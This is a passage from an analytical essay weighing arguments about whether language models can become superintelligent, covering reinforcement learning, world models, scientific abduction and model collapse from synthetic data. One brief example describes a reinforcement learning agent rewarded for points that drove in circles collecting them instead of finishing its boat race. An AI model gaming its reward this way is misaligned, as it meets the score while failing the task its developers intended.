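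This may be the central disagreement. Language models can already do mathematics, which squirrels can't, but they lack some abilities that squirrels have. If superintelligence means outperforming experts at intellectual work, the thin layer of abilities that squirrels lack might be what matters. Sutton would reply that this layer depends on the abilities beneath it.

In 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the field has yet to produce a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. In Go and formal mathematics, people supply the rules. He argues that the real world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's model of it will always be a rough approximation and need correcting. However, according to the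 podcast's summary, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### What a text predictor knows about its world

Patel told Sutton that language models contain the best world models anyone has built, but Sutton doubted that they contain any. Transformer describes two experiments, one suggesting that language models contain world models and the other suggesting that they don't.

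In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from Othello, a strategy game played on a grid. They never showed it the board or gave it the rules. Yet they found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and the model used it to play. Keeping track of the position makes moves easier to predict, so the network learned to do it during training.

A later team trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the next turn almost flawlessly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes and physical impossibilities.

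So a model can predict well whether its map is sound or broken, and testing it on more of the same routes won't reveal which. Othello has a small board and exact rules, which might make a faithful representation easier to learn. Both experiments used models built for a single task, so they provide little evidence about how accurately a frontier model represents the world. But they refute both the general claim that a next-token predictor can't have a world model and the opposite claim that accurate prediction guarantees one.

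Systems built specifically as world models have similar trouble. Google's Genie 3 generates an interactive scene from a text prompt. World Labs, a start-up with a similar product, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". The head of Odyssey, another such start-up, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They need far more data to improve, data that is harder to find than text, and companies are paying people to wear head cameras while they cook and do the laundry.

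### Starting without human data

David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data at all. He is basing this approach on AlphaZero, which he helped create. The way AlphaZero learned chess might also work for protein folding, even though its chess skills would not carry over.

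Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't for a long time, so for now one can only judge the idea. The obvious difficulty is finding a reliable score outside board games. In OpenAI's early days, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a boat race, and it drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

A system that learns from experience doesn't necessarily learn as quickly as a person, either. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, but its cars still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason. Florida requires teenagers to complete 50 hours of supervised driving before they can get a licence. Waymo's system learns from experience but lacks whatever lets people learn to drive so quickly.

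### The elephant and the mountain

Defenders of language models tend to answer Sutton by pointing to reinforcement learning. In July 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this answer gives reinforcement learning too much credit. He thinks models still get their abilities mainly from imitating human text, both in pretraining and in the later stage where they copy good answers, and far less from reinforcement learning.

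Byrnes first argues that RLVR gives a model far less information than pretraining does. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in RLVR it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that even if RLVR took half of all the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

His second argument is that chains of thought are still mostly readable. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so reinforcement learning does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain English. If reinforcement learning had transformed the models, Byrnes would expect their reasoning to look more like random tokens. He also notes that companies still spend money on expert-written text for models to imitate, and cites some experiments in which models without RLVR came close to those with it.

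He divides the credit between imitation and reinforcement learning by counting how many times each doubles the success rate. In an invented example, a randomly initialised network would succeed at a task once in 10^100 attempts. Imitation raises this to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation accounts for about 322 doublings and reinforcement learning for about 10.

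In the comments, several readers objected that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining has to store countless facts, such as which pastry a Norwegian bakery is known for, while a general method of reasoning might take up very little space. One reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their computation on reinforcement learning if it is so inefficient. Byrnes answered that it makes a small change to the model that is very valuable to its developers, and they have no way to get that change with less computation unless a better model already exists to copy.

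Another reader pointed out that mathematicians also write their notes in ordinary language, even when the insight behind them was new and wordless. Byrnes replied with the example of a teenager who takes a first course in number theory and becomes a leading expert decades later. Her younger self would not understand her later notes, and he thinks reinforcement learning has not changed language models nearly that much.

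Byrnes limits his criticism of reinforcement learning to its use on language models. It took AlphaZero past centuries of accumulated chess and Go knowledge in training runs of about 72 hours, but he says nothing similar has happened with language models. A commenter replied that Go has convenient properties that most fields lack. Byrnes said this strengthened his point, since imitation does give language models a vast body of connected knowledge.

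He is probably right about where most of the knowledge comes from, but that doesn't show where progress will stop. In his own example, the last ten doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds. In another, similar example of his, a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, but at 95% per step, it succeeds about a third of the time. The base model could already get each step right sometimes, but the ability to solve the whole problem is in practice new.

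Byrnes also believes that language models will never be able to figure things out over long periods as people can, but he says he is stating this opinion without defending it. His argument about imitation doesn't establish it, but does suggest that models will be strongest where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. If so, their success there is weaker evidence of how well they will do in fields that have only one of the two.

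### Can a fixed network form a new concept?

The objections so far mostly count against the claim that scaling leads directly to superintelligence. If language models can't form new concepts, that also counts against the indirect route, in which they automate AI research, because they couldn't invent what they lack.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like "a very, very dense net", in which more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave holes. He thinks the human mind works by continually updating a graph of concepts, while a trained model has fixed weights and can only recombine what it has stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic system that manipulates explicit concepts.

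In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. It proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. The article's writer and her editor then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design that looked passable to their untrained eyes. Scientists have published papers on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so the example can't show that either system invented anything.

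Fixed weights also don't imply fixed concepts. A computer's circuits never change, yet it can run programs its designers never imagined. A language model can define a new idea in its chain of thought and reason with it. A more serious doubt is whether it can retain such ideas and build on them for years.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case and derives the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents an explanation for it. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't do abduction.

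His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see objects drop as they do on Earth. He concluded that, locally, gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

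Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It might even catch a mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it couldn't have found the starting principle, because it has no experience of falling or of weight. He proposes giving an AI a simulated world where it can intervene, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

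The argument from missing error applies to pretraining, but a finished model can look for contradictions between theories. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could plausibly have noticed that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He is right that noticing a conflict is different from resolving it, but he doesn't show that a model can't resolve one.

The need for a body is also doubtful, since Einstein never stood in a box accelerating through space. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) suggests that his insight may have depended less on embodiment than on a relation between representations, which a diagram can also reveal. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) denies that every act of scientific abduction requires continuous contact with the physical world, and notes that one documented counterexample is enough to refute a universal "cannot". Others doubt that "the jump"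 is one thing. In the responses reviewed in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), one critic wants separate tests for the different mechanisms involved, and another suspects that the hardest part is giving up an axiom one already holds.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so AI's recent mathematical discoveries don't refute it. He says new ideas in mathematics and computer science would still need a jump, but they would require simulating a formal system rather than the physical world. A language model can already experiment in these fields by writing and running code. AI research is largely this kind of work, so his argument is weakest for the field that matters most to the indirect route.

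### Proofs that would rule out people too

In 2025, some critics claimed to have proved mathematically that language models, or even all algorithms, can never be generally intelligent.

A common method is diagonalisation, which starts with a numbered list of every program that answers questions and a numbered list of the questions. We then define a task in which the right answer to question 1 differs from program 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from program 2's, and so on. Every program on the list gets at least one answer wrong, so no program is perfect at every task. The mathematics is sound, but it shows very little. A program might fail only on one contrived question, and no sensible definition of superintelligence demands perfection on every conceivable task, which people don't achieve either.

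Another kind of proof is meant to show that finding a program that behaves like a person is intractable, meaning the computation required grows explosively with the size of the problem. Such results concern the worst case, in which the behaviour to be learned could be almost anything, but human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Besides, evolution and childhood learning produced human intelligence with limited resources, so either the proof doesn't apply to them or one of its assumptions is false.

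A good test for any of these proofs is to replace "language model" with "brain" and see whether the steps still work. If they do, the proof rules out human intelligence too. A defender of the proof could avoid this result by claiming, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that the brain does something no algorithm can, but the conclusion would then depend on that claim, which few neuroscientists accept.

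A proof could pass the test by relying on a limit specific to language models. One such limit is the fixed amount of computation a transformer can do before it produces each token, but chains of thought already get around it.

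## The case that the gains will stay narrow

Other critics accept that the methods work and expect language models to keep improving. They doubt that this will lead to general intelligence, because models might get better at some kinds of task but stay bad at others that matter more. If AI research is one of the tasks they stay bad at, this also counts against the indirect route.

### Stronger every year and no more general

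In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to a 2023 post about the view that language models would plateau, saying he now regrets the word "plateau". His example is the chess program Stockfish. Each new version easily beats the one before, with no sign of levelling off, but chess engines aren't going to take over the world. On a test with equal numbers of chess puzzles and sports-trivia questions, an engine would score 50% however good it got at chess.

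Byrnes expects that language models will always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new approach to AI, even with bigger base models and ever more reinforcement learning. He expects them to help with that research only in the way that code libraries and shared repositories help now.

If Byrnes is right, a steadily rising score is no argument against the critics. But his comparison shows only that a system can keep improving without becoming general, not that language models are such a system. Stockfish can't attempt the trivia questions, and its developers never wanted it to, whereas the developers of language models add new kinds of task every year. Anyone who holds Byrnes's view therefore has to say which abilities will stay out of reach, and AI keeps gaining abilities that people didn't expect. After the news in December 2026 that AI had found weaknesses in widely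 used cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that anyone who thinks AI will do only a fixed list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise". Byrnes could answer that a flaw in a cipher, like a proof, is easy to check once someone has found it.

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that users care about new abilities, and that no known regularity governs when those appear as a model's loss falls. They also warned that a trend can end without any hint in the curve, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and helped too little. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Their point about scaling laws is sound, but it doesn't justify that much confidence, because a curve that can't predict new abilities can't rule them out either.

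### Skill in scattered spots

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) gives a more detailed argument, which comes down to four testable claims. Thane Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

Ruthenis argues that a model can be excellent at one task and hopeless at a very similar one, even when any person who can do the first can do the second. In his view, models are competent only at problems whose solutions were in their training data and at problems very close to those. He thinks they look more general than they are because people have a poor grasp of what that data contains. One could test this by taking tasks that a model does well and changing each in ways that a competent person would barely notice. If Ruthenis is right, the model's success rate should fall steeply.

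Taken literally, the claim is now false for mathematics, though Ruthenis made an exception for that field from the start. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the model had no earlier proof to copy.

A commenter who uses models for mathematical research offered a different view, that models' grasp of everything is somewhat blurry but each generation has a finer "conceptual resolution". Models could once multiply only one-digit numbers and later managed two-digit ones, but they still failed with enough digits. The commenter saw similar progress in research. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about the commenter's notes, and Claude 4 could sometimes add a good step or two to an unfinished proof. Ruthenis agreed that resolution was improving and that perfect resolution would bring real innovation, but he thought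 the improvement had slowed, so the two disagreed largely about speed.

Ruthenis also claims that users do more of the thinking than they notice. When people brainstorm with a model, they pick out the promising idea and the model elaborates on it. Each choice contributes little information, but the result depends on it. Picking the right one of eight suggestions five times in a row takes only 15 bits, yet random choices would succeed only once in 32,768 tries. Ruthenis thinks that models on their own choose the obviously right ideas no more often than chance. He saw the same reliance on human choices in one reported case of scientific innovation by AI. The scientists had chosen a problem that they already knew held an easy discovery, which he considers about 90% of the work, and then picked the correct hypothesis from the model's list.

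### Two unfinished papers

Researchers could test this claim by letting the model make the choices and having experts judge the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. The researchers gave frontier agents the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online. The papers' authors, who had thought about the questions for months, judged the results.

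Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents did all the engineering without help, but judges rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the judges, then quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own AI reviews turned up serious problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

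This fits Ruthenis's claim well, since the agents had promising ideas and failed to recognise them. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. The research team disagrees about the cause. Some members think the agents lack creativity, while others think they committed to an early conclusion and couldn't make good use of feedback. A reader of the essay pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend partly on the software around the model. Better software might fix some of these failures without a better model.

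### Losing the thread

Ruthenis also expects models to lose track of the goal in long projects, as details accumulate that match nothing they have memorised. He noted in early 2025 that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and that game-playing agents got stuck in loops. One could test the claim by adding more and more interdependent details to a project while keeping every step equally easy.

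In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, Byrnes separated this kind of complexity from length. Suppose Alice has been working on a project for months. If Bob, a clever newcomer, could take over after a short talk and a look at her notes, Byrnes expects that future models will probably manage such a project, however long it takes. If Bob would need months to learn the project, Byrnes expects models to struggle "now and forever". Models should therefore do better on the first kind of project than on the second, even when both are the same length, and testing this would be a sharper experiment than timing tasks. Another commenter thought that skill at projects that are easy to hand over might already be enough to speed up AI research significantly. Ruthenis doubted that many real projects are so easy to hand over. He added that someone still has to know which details to keep at each step, which can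 be as hard as the project itself.

His last claim is that reinforcement learning lets a model work for longer but doesn't teach it a general way of working. He would have expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that let them reason productively for any length of time. Instead, they seemed to have a fixed limit, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. He expects the same of agents, with each small extension requiring much more computation.

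One can check this by comparing the length of the tasks that models complete with the compute used to train them. In a later post, Ruthenis cited an estimate that this length doubles every four to seven months, or grows between three and eight times a year. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, that is a better return than he predicted. He could reply that such estimates rest on METR's test tasks, which have unrealistically clean settings. The growth also doesn't show that any model has learned to work without a limit on task length.

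Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, agreed that staying on track through long projects is the key ability. But he thought that models had been gaining it for years, and that training in varied environments would teach it as a general skill. For example, a model that learns to prove theorems requiring months of exploration would have to learn which intermediate results are useful, even though no program scores usefulness directly.

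Ruthenis doubted that such training could get started, because a model with no sense of which intermediate results matter might need a million attempts of a million tokens each to prove one such theorem. Kokotajlo guessed that developers would work up to it by doubling the average length of the training problems every six months, which would take them from one hour to a full working year in five and a half years. Ruthenis predicted that this would fail beyond some level of complexity, because he thinks a model represents a problem as an overlap of memorised templates instead of forming a fresh understanding of it. The growth in task length so far favours Kokotajlo, but Ruthenis didn't say where the limit lies, so further growth couldn't rule it out.

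### Can small improvements add up to a new kind of AI?

Even if Ruthenis is right about existing models, developers keep changing them. One commenter compared this to evolution, which produced human intelligence gradually. Ruthenis answered that evolution is a continuous search, in which small changes to DNA can lead from any organism to any other. Training a neural network is similar, with parameters in place of DNA. But he considered invention a discrete search, since nobody invented the aeroplane by adjusting carriages or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT.

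Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that steady progress doesn't require a continuous path between designs, only many separate improvements that add up. In one public contest, programmers came up with 21 innovations that together cut the time needed to train a small language model by a factor of 15, with each making training about 14% faster on average. Kwa also disputed that the transformer had been a sudden leap. Several of its components already existed, and a graph of prediction error over time shows practically no jump when it was introduced.

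Ruthenis then withdrew the claim that no continuous path exists, but still argued that the best technology for a job is often replaced by one that was developed separately. Cars, for example, replaced horses but did not come from improving them. Kwa agreed, but noted that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. Both could be right if AGI comes from a different line of research and at first looks like a modest improvement.

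Whether superintelligence would descend from today's language models matters less than it seems to, because AI companies aren't committed to one design. Ruthenis says the missing piece might be just "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture", and he doesn't think many new insights are needed. A company that found such a tweak would probably still call the result a language model.

### A normal technology

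Narayanan and Kapoor now say less about the limits of scaling and more about the limits of the world around the models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate species. A technology can be normal in their sense and still have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

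Narayanan expects the change to take decades because organisations have to rebuild themselves around a new technology. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little, and they took 40 years to work out how to lay out a factory to benefit from electricity. He holds this view "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds its own successors. He takes that possibility seriously, but expects the early gains to be in speed and efficiency, which a machine can measure, and not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

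Kapoor and Narayanan add that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. If AI made half the work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, research would go less than twice as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than the speed of progress in AI capabilities will.

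Most of this is about how fast AI will change society, and a superintelligent system could exist for years before it changed much. Narayanan also argues against superintelligence itself, on the grounds that some tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome, such as predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, and that people who use AI become more capable as it improves. But Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a system to beat experts who can't predict next year's weather either. Those experts also have only the technology of 2010, whereas Narayanan compares AI acting alone with people who use AI, which is a much harder standard to meet.

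### Rules inside the machine

Marcus has long complained that neural networks are unreliable. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, as ordinary computer programs do. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) rejects the idea that "scaling is all you need" and calls such hybrids the most promising path to AI that reasons robustly.

Narayanan's keynote offers some support for the complaint. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here included whether an agent succeeds every time at the same task and whether it can tell that it has failed. A benchmark score usually hides such differences. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail at random 30% of the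 time on every task. The second agent would have less than a 3% chance of getting a daily job right ten days in a row. Such unreliability hardly matters in formal mathematics, because a proof checker rejects the failures, but it matters a great deal where nothing catches the errors.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus claimed "massive vindication" from the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found that the code is centred on a 3,167-line file that has 486 branch points and matches patterns by fixed rules. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it combines a language model with such rules, not because of scaling.

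The file shows that Anthropic put conventional software around its model, but not how much that software contributes. Measuring that would require running old and new models inside the same software, and the same model inside old and new software. A language model that runs code or calls a proof checker is also consistent with what its builders describe. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast included gains from giving models tools, and RLVR requires a program that checks results. If a language model with a proof checker became superintelligent, its builders could fairly say that this had been their plan.

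People still disagree about who supplies the rules. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises a hybrid that was nearly a hundred times more energy-efficient than its rival, but calls the approach "just a starting point". The hybrid was built for one purpose, and he would like a general system that works out what each occasion requires. A coding agent already does some of this when it writes a program for a particular problem. The gains will stay narrow if people have to design new rules for every field, but if models can write their own, Marcus's requirement is no obstacle to scaling.

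### What would change their minds

When a commenter asked what evidence would change his mind, Ruthenis gave several examples. Models might suggest useful hypotheses in his own field, build a huge codebase for a new problem without help, play games such as Pokémon well without having trained on them, or do well on Millennium Prize problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Competent people might also start taking research directions and business ideas from models instead of supplying them. Another commenter objected that such models would practically be AGI already, so the list gave no early warning, and Ruthenis called the complaint valid.

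Others in the discussion proposed more modest tests, such as having models play new computer games against average people or find and complete jobs on freelance sites. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to regularly repeat their experiment with unpublished papers and to watch whether success at checkable tasks is enough to speed up AI progress in general. Byrnes's claim would be wrong if language models invented a new approach to AI. A network that was reliable without any symbolic parts would refute Marcus, but few developers are trying to build one.

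A model that took on open-ended research in an unfamiliar field, chose its own subproblems for months without human steering, and produced work that experts in the field wanted to build on should count against all of these arguments. It would have to succeed at most of a set of projects chosen in advance, so that nobody could pick out the lucky ones afterwards. Marcus could still credit the model's symbolic tools, but he could no longer call the system unreliable or its abilities narrow.

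## Can a model learn from text that models wrote?

The loop that Gwern described requires each model to learn from its predecessor's output. Any plan to train beyond the stock of human text also relies on text that models wrote. Developers now train on trillions of model-written tokens and their models keep improving, though many people find the idea absurd. They argue that a model can only write down what it already knows, mistakes included, so training on its output should at best waste computation. Whether models can keep improving this way depends on where the information in the new text comes from, which differs between methods.

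### How developers make it

The most common way to make synthetic pretraining data is to have a language model rewrite web pages. A developer picks documents from a web crawl and gives each one to a model, often a small one, with an instruction such as "Rewrite the document to create a mathematical word problem". Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used that instruction in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, and also had models turn pages into tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. The rewriting model takes the facts from the original page and puts them in a form that is easier to learn from. The developer then adds the rewritten text to the training data, along with ordinary web text.

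Microsoft's phi models popularized another method, in which a model writes textbook-style lessons and exercises from scratch. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to write much the same lesson, so the developer starts each request from a different seed topic. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew random keywords from a web crawl and asked a model for chapters on those topics, written for various audiences. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. With this method, the facts come from the generator's memory, so its errors end up in the training data too.

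In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. In the simplest form, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student trains on the answers. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026) used science and maths questions that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had expanded from a set of good seed problems. The student can also write its own answers and learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token, which show where those answers went wrong.

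A model can also learn from its own successes, as in Gwern's loop, where the developer keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. The simplest version is rejection sampling. When the model fails, STaR, a method from 2022, gives it the right answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads there. Neither method filters out bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and on a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

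A model can also invent the tasks. For example, it can write a programming problem with tests, and the developer then runs the tests on a reference solution and an empty one. If the reference solution fails or the empty one passes, the developer drops the task. The developer can use the remaining tasks to generate as many checked attempts as it is willing to pay for.

### What the makers of open models disclose

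The leading companies say little about their training data, but some developers of open models publish a good deal. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six models and the release of their training data, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Four of the six trained on a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

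The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), about 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of it.

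Other developers use datasets or models that someone else made. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, which combine web pages with model-written versions of those pages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic data written partly by stronger open models. A quirk in one popular dataset, or in one popular model used to write training data, could therefore spread to many models.

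Nvidia also reports gains from synthetic text in areas where human text is scarce. In one test described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic legal data to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia had a model translate English documents into twelve languages, mostly Indian ones, and kept only the translations that passed a quality check. Making Indian-language text 10% of the training mix helped substantially, and raising its share further added less.

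### How copying loses information

The critics' objection can be stated mathematically as the data processing inequality. If a model knows about the world only through a dataset, nothing it writes can contain more information about the world than the dataset did. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* adds that models judge their own work unreliably, so repeated self-correction soon stops helping, and that training on model output reduces variety.

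A simple example shows how variety disappears. Suppose you draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, and repeat the process with the new distribution. The usual fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is smaller than σ² on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Their average squared distance from the true mean is expected to be σ², and the expected squared distance between the two means is σ²/n, so the expected variance of the fit is σ² − σ²/n, or σ²(1 − 1/n). After k rounds, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^k. With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance is expected to remain after 100 rounds.

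Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, but the model still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. If the variance goes up by 10% and then down by 10%, it ends up 1% lower. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that, with this correction, the variance goes to zero in a number of rounds roughly proportional to n.

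They also worked out how fast a model that learns only word frequencies loses words. A word that occurs once in the original text has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, but a word that occurs 100 times has more than a 99.9% chance of surviving ten rounds. So collapse removes rare things first, and it could be very slow with samples as large as those in real training.

The experiment that made model collapse famous was much harsher than real training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They had the model write continuations for every 64-token block of that text, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. They generated the text by searching for probable continuations, which removes unusual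 text faster than sampling at random. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

### Keeping the human text

In practice, developers keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much keeping it matters. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on stories like the originals rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were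 added to the old ones.

More data can't be the whole explanation, because models still got worse when the researchers replaced the old stories with ever larger synthetic collections. In a simpler mathematical model, they showed why the originals matter. If each round replaces the data, the error grows by the same amount every time. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are. (The "real" stories in the experiment had themselves been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so what mattered there was keeping a fixed original, human or not.)

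Gwern concludes in the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the collapse results don't apply to any realistic way of training language models. That seems right for complete collapse, but a model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. For synthetic text to make a model better, something has to be added to the text.

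### What a filter adds

A model that writes text at temperature 1 picks each token with exactly the probability it calculated. If it then trains on everything it wrote, its parameters don't change on average. Let q(x) be the probability the model gives to a text x. Training on x moves the parameters in the direction ∇log q(x). Averaged over the model's own samples, this is Σ q(x)∇log q(x) = Σ∇q(x) = ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The only change left is random drift, which shrinks the variance in the toy case. At a lower temperature the model changes on average, but only by giving more probability to what was already likely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that replacing the data did more damage at temperature 0.3 than at 1.

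Now suppose that a filter keeps only a fraction p of the samples. Every text that passes becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and every other text becomes impossible. Each kept sample therefore adds at most log₂(1/p) bits of information. A filter that keeps half the samples adds at most one bit per kept sample, and one that keeps 1 in 1,024 adds at most ten. A filter that discards texts at random adds nothing. Gwern similarly estimates that a person who picks one sample out of 1,024 adds just under ten bits.

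The filter supplies very little information compared with human text, as Byrnes argued about RLVR. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.92, 1,000 tokens of human text contain about 2,800 bits the model couldn't predict. But as his critics replied, some bits matter more than others, and the filter's few bits can all concern whether the answer is right. However, each further bit from the filter doubles the number of attempts needed.

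*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can often produce a good answer but fail to pick it out from its other answers, so it can gain a lot from an external filter. The researchers trained a transformer to estimate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, numbers that a short program can calculate exactly. When the model generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time.

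The filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it keeps a share a of the correct examples and a share b of the wrong ones. In an idealised case with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model learns the task perfectly as long as the filter leaves more correct examples than wrong ones, which happens when the share of wrong examples before filtering is below 1/(1 + b/a). A filter that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones can therefore handle data that is almost 75% wrong. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in practice, other researchers have found that a checked subset can beat unchecked synthetic data by a wide margin, and in some settings even the full human-written dataset.

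This partly answers the objection. A model can't gain information from nothing, but a proof checker, a set of tests or a person's correction can supply it. The information may also come from the world, as when a model writes a report from private documents that its successor will never see.

Computation is the less obvious source. The data processing inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions from data. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work it out from the rules alone in reasonable time. Gwern points out that one can have Stockfish play many games and train a language model on the transcripts. The games contain no information that the rules don't already imply, yet the model learns to play fairly well without searching because it has stored the results of Stockfish's computation.

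Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. That output contains information the student lacks, so distillation is excellent for catching up, but the company with the best model has no better teacher to copy. It can only use its own model as the teacher, after giving that model more time, better tools or a checker.

### Mixing synthetic and human text

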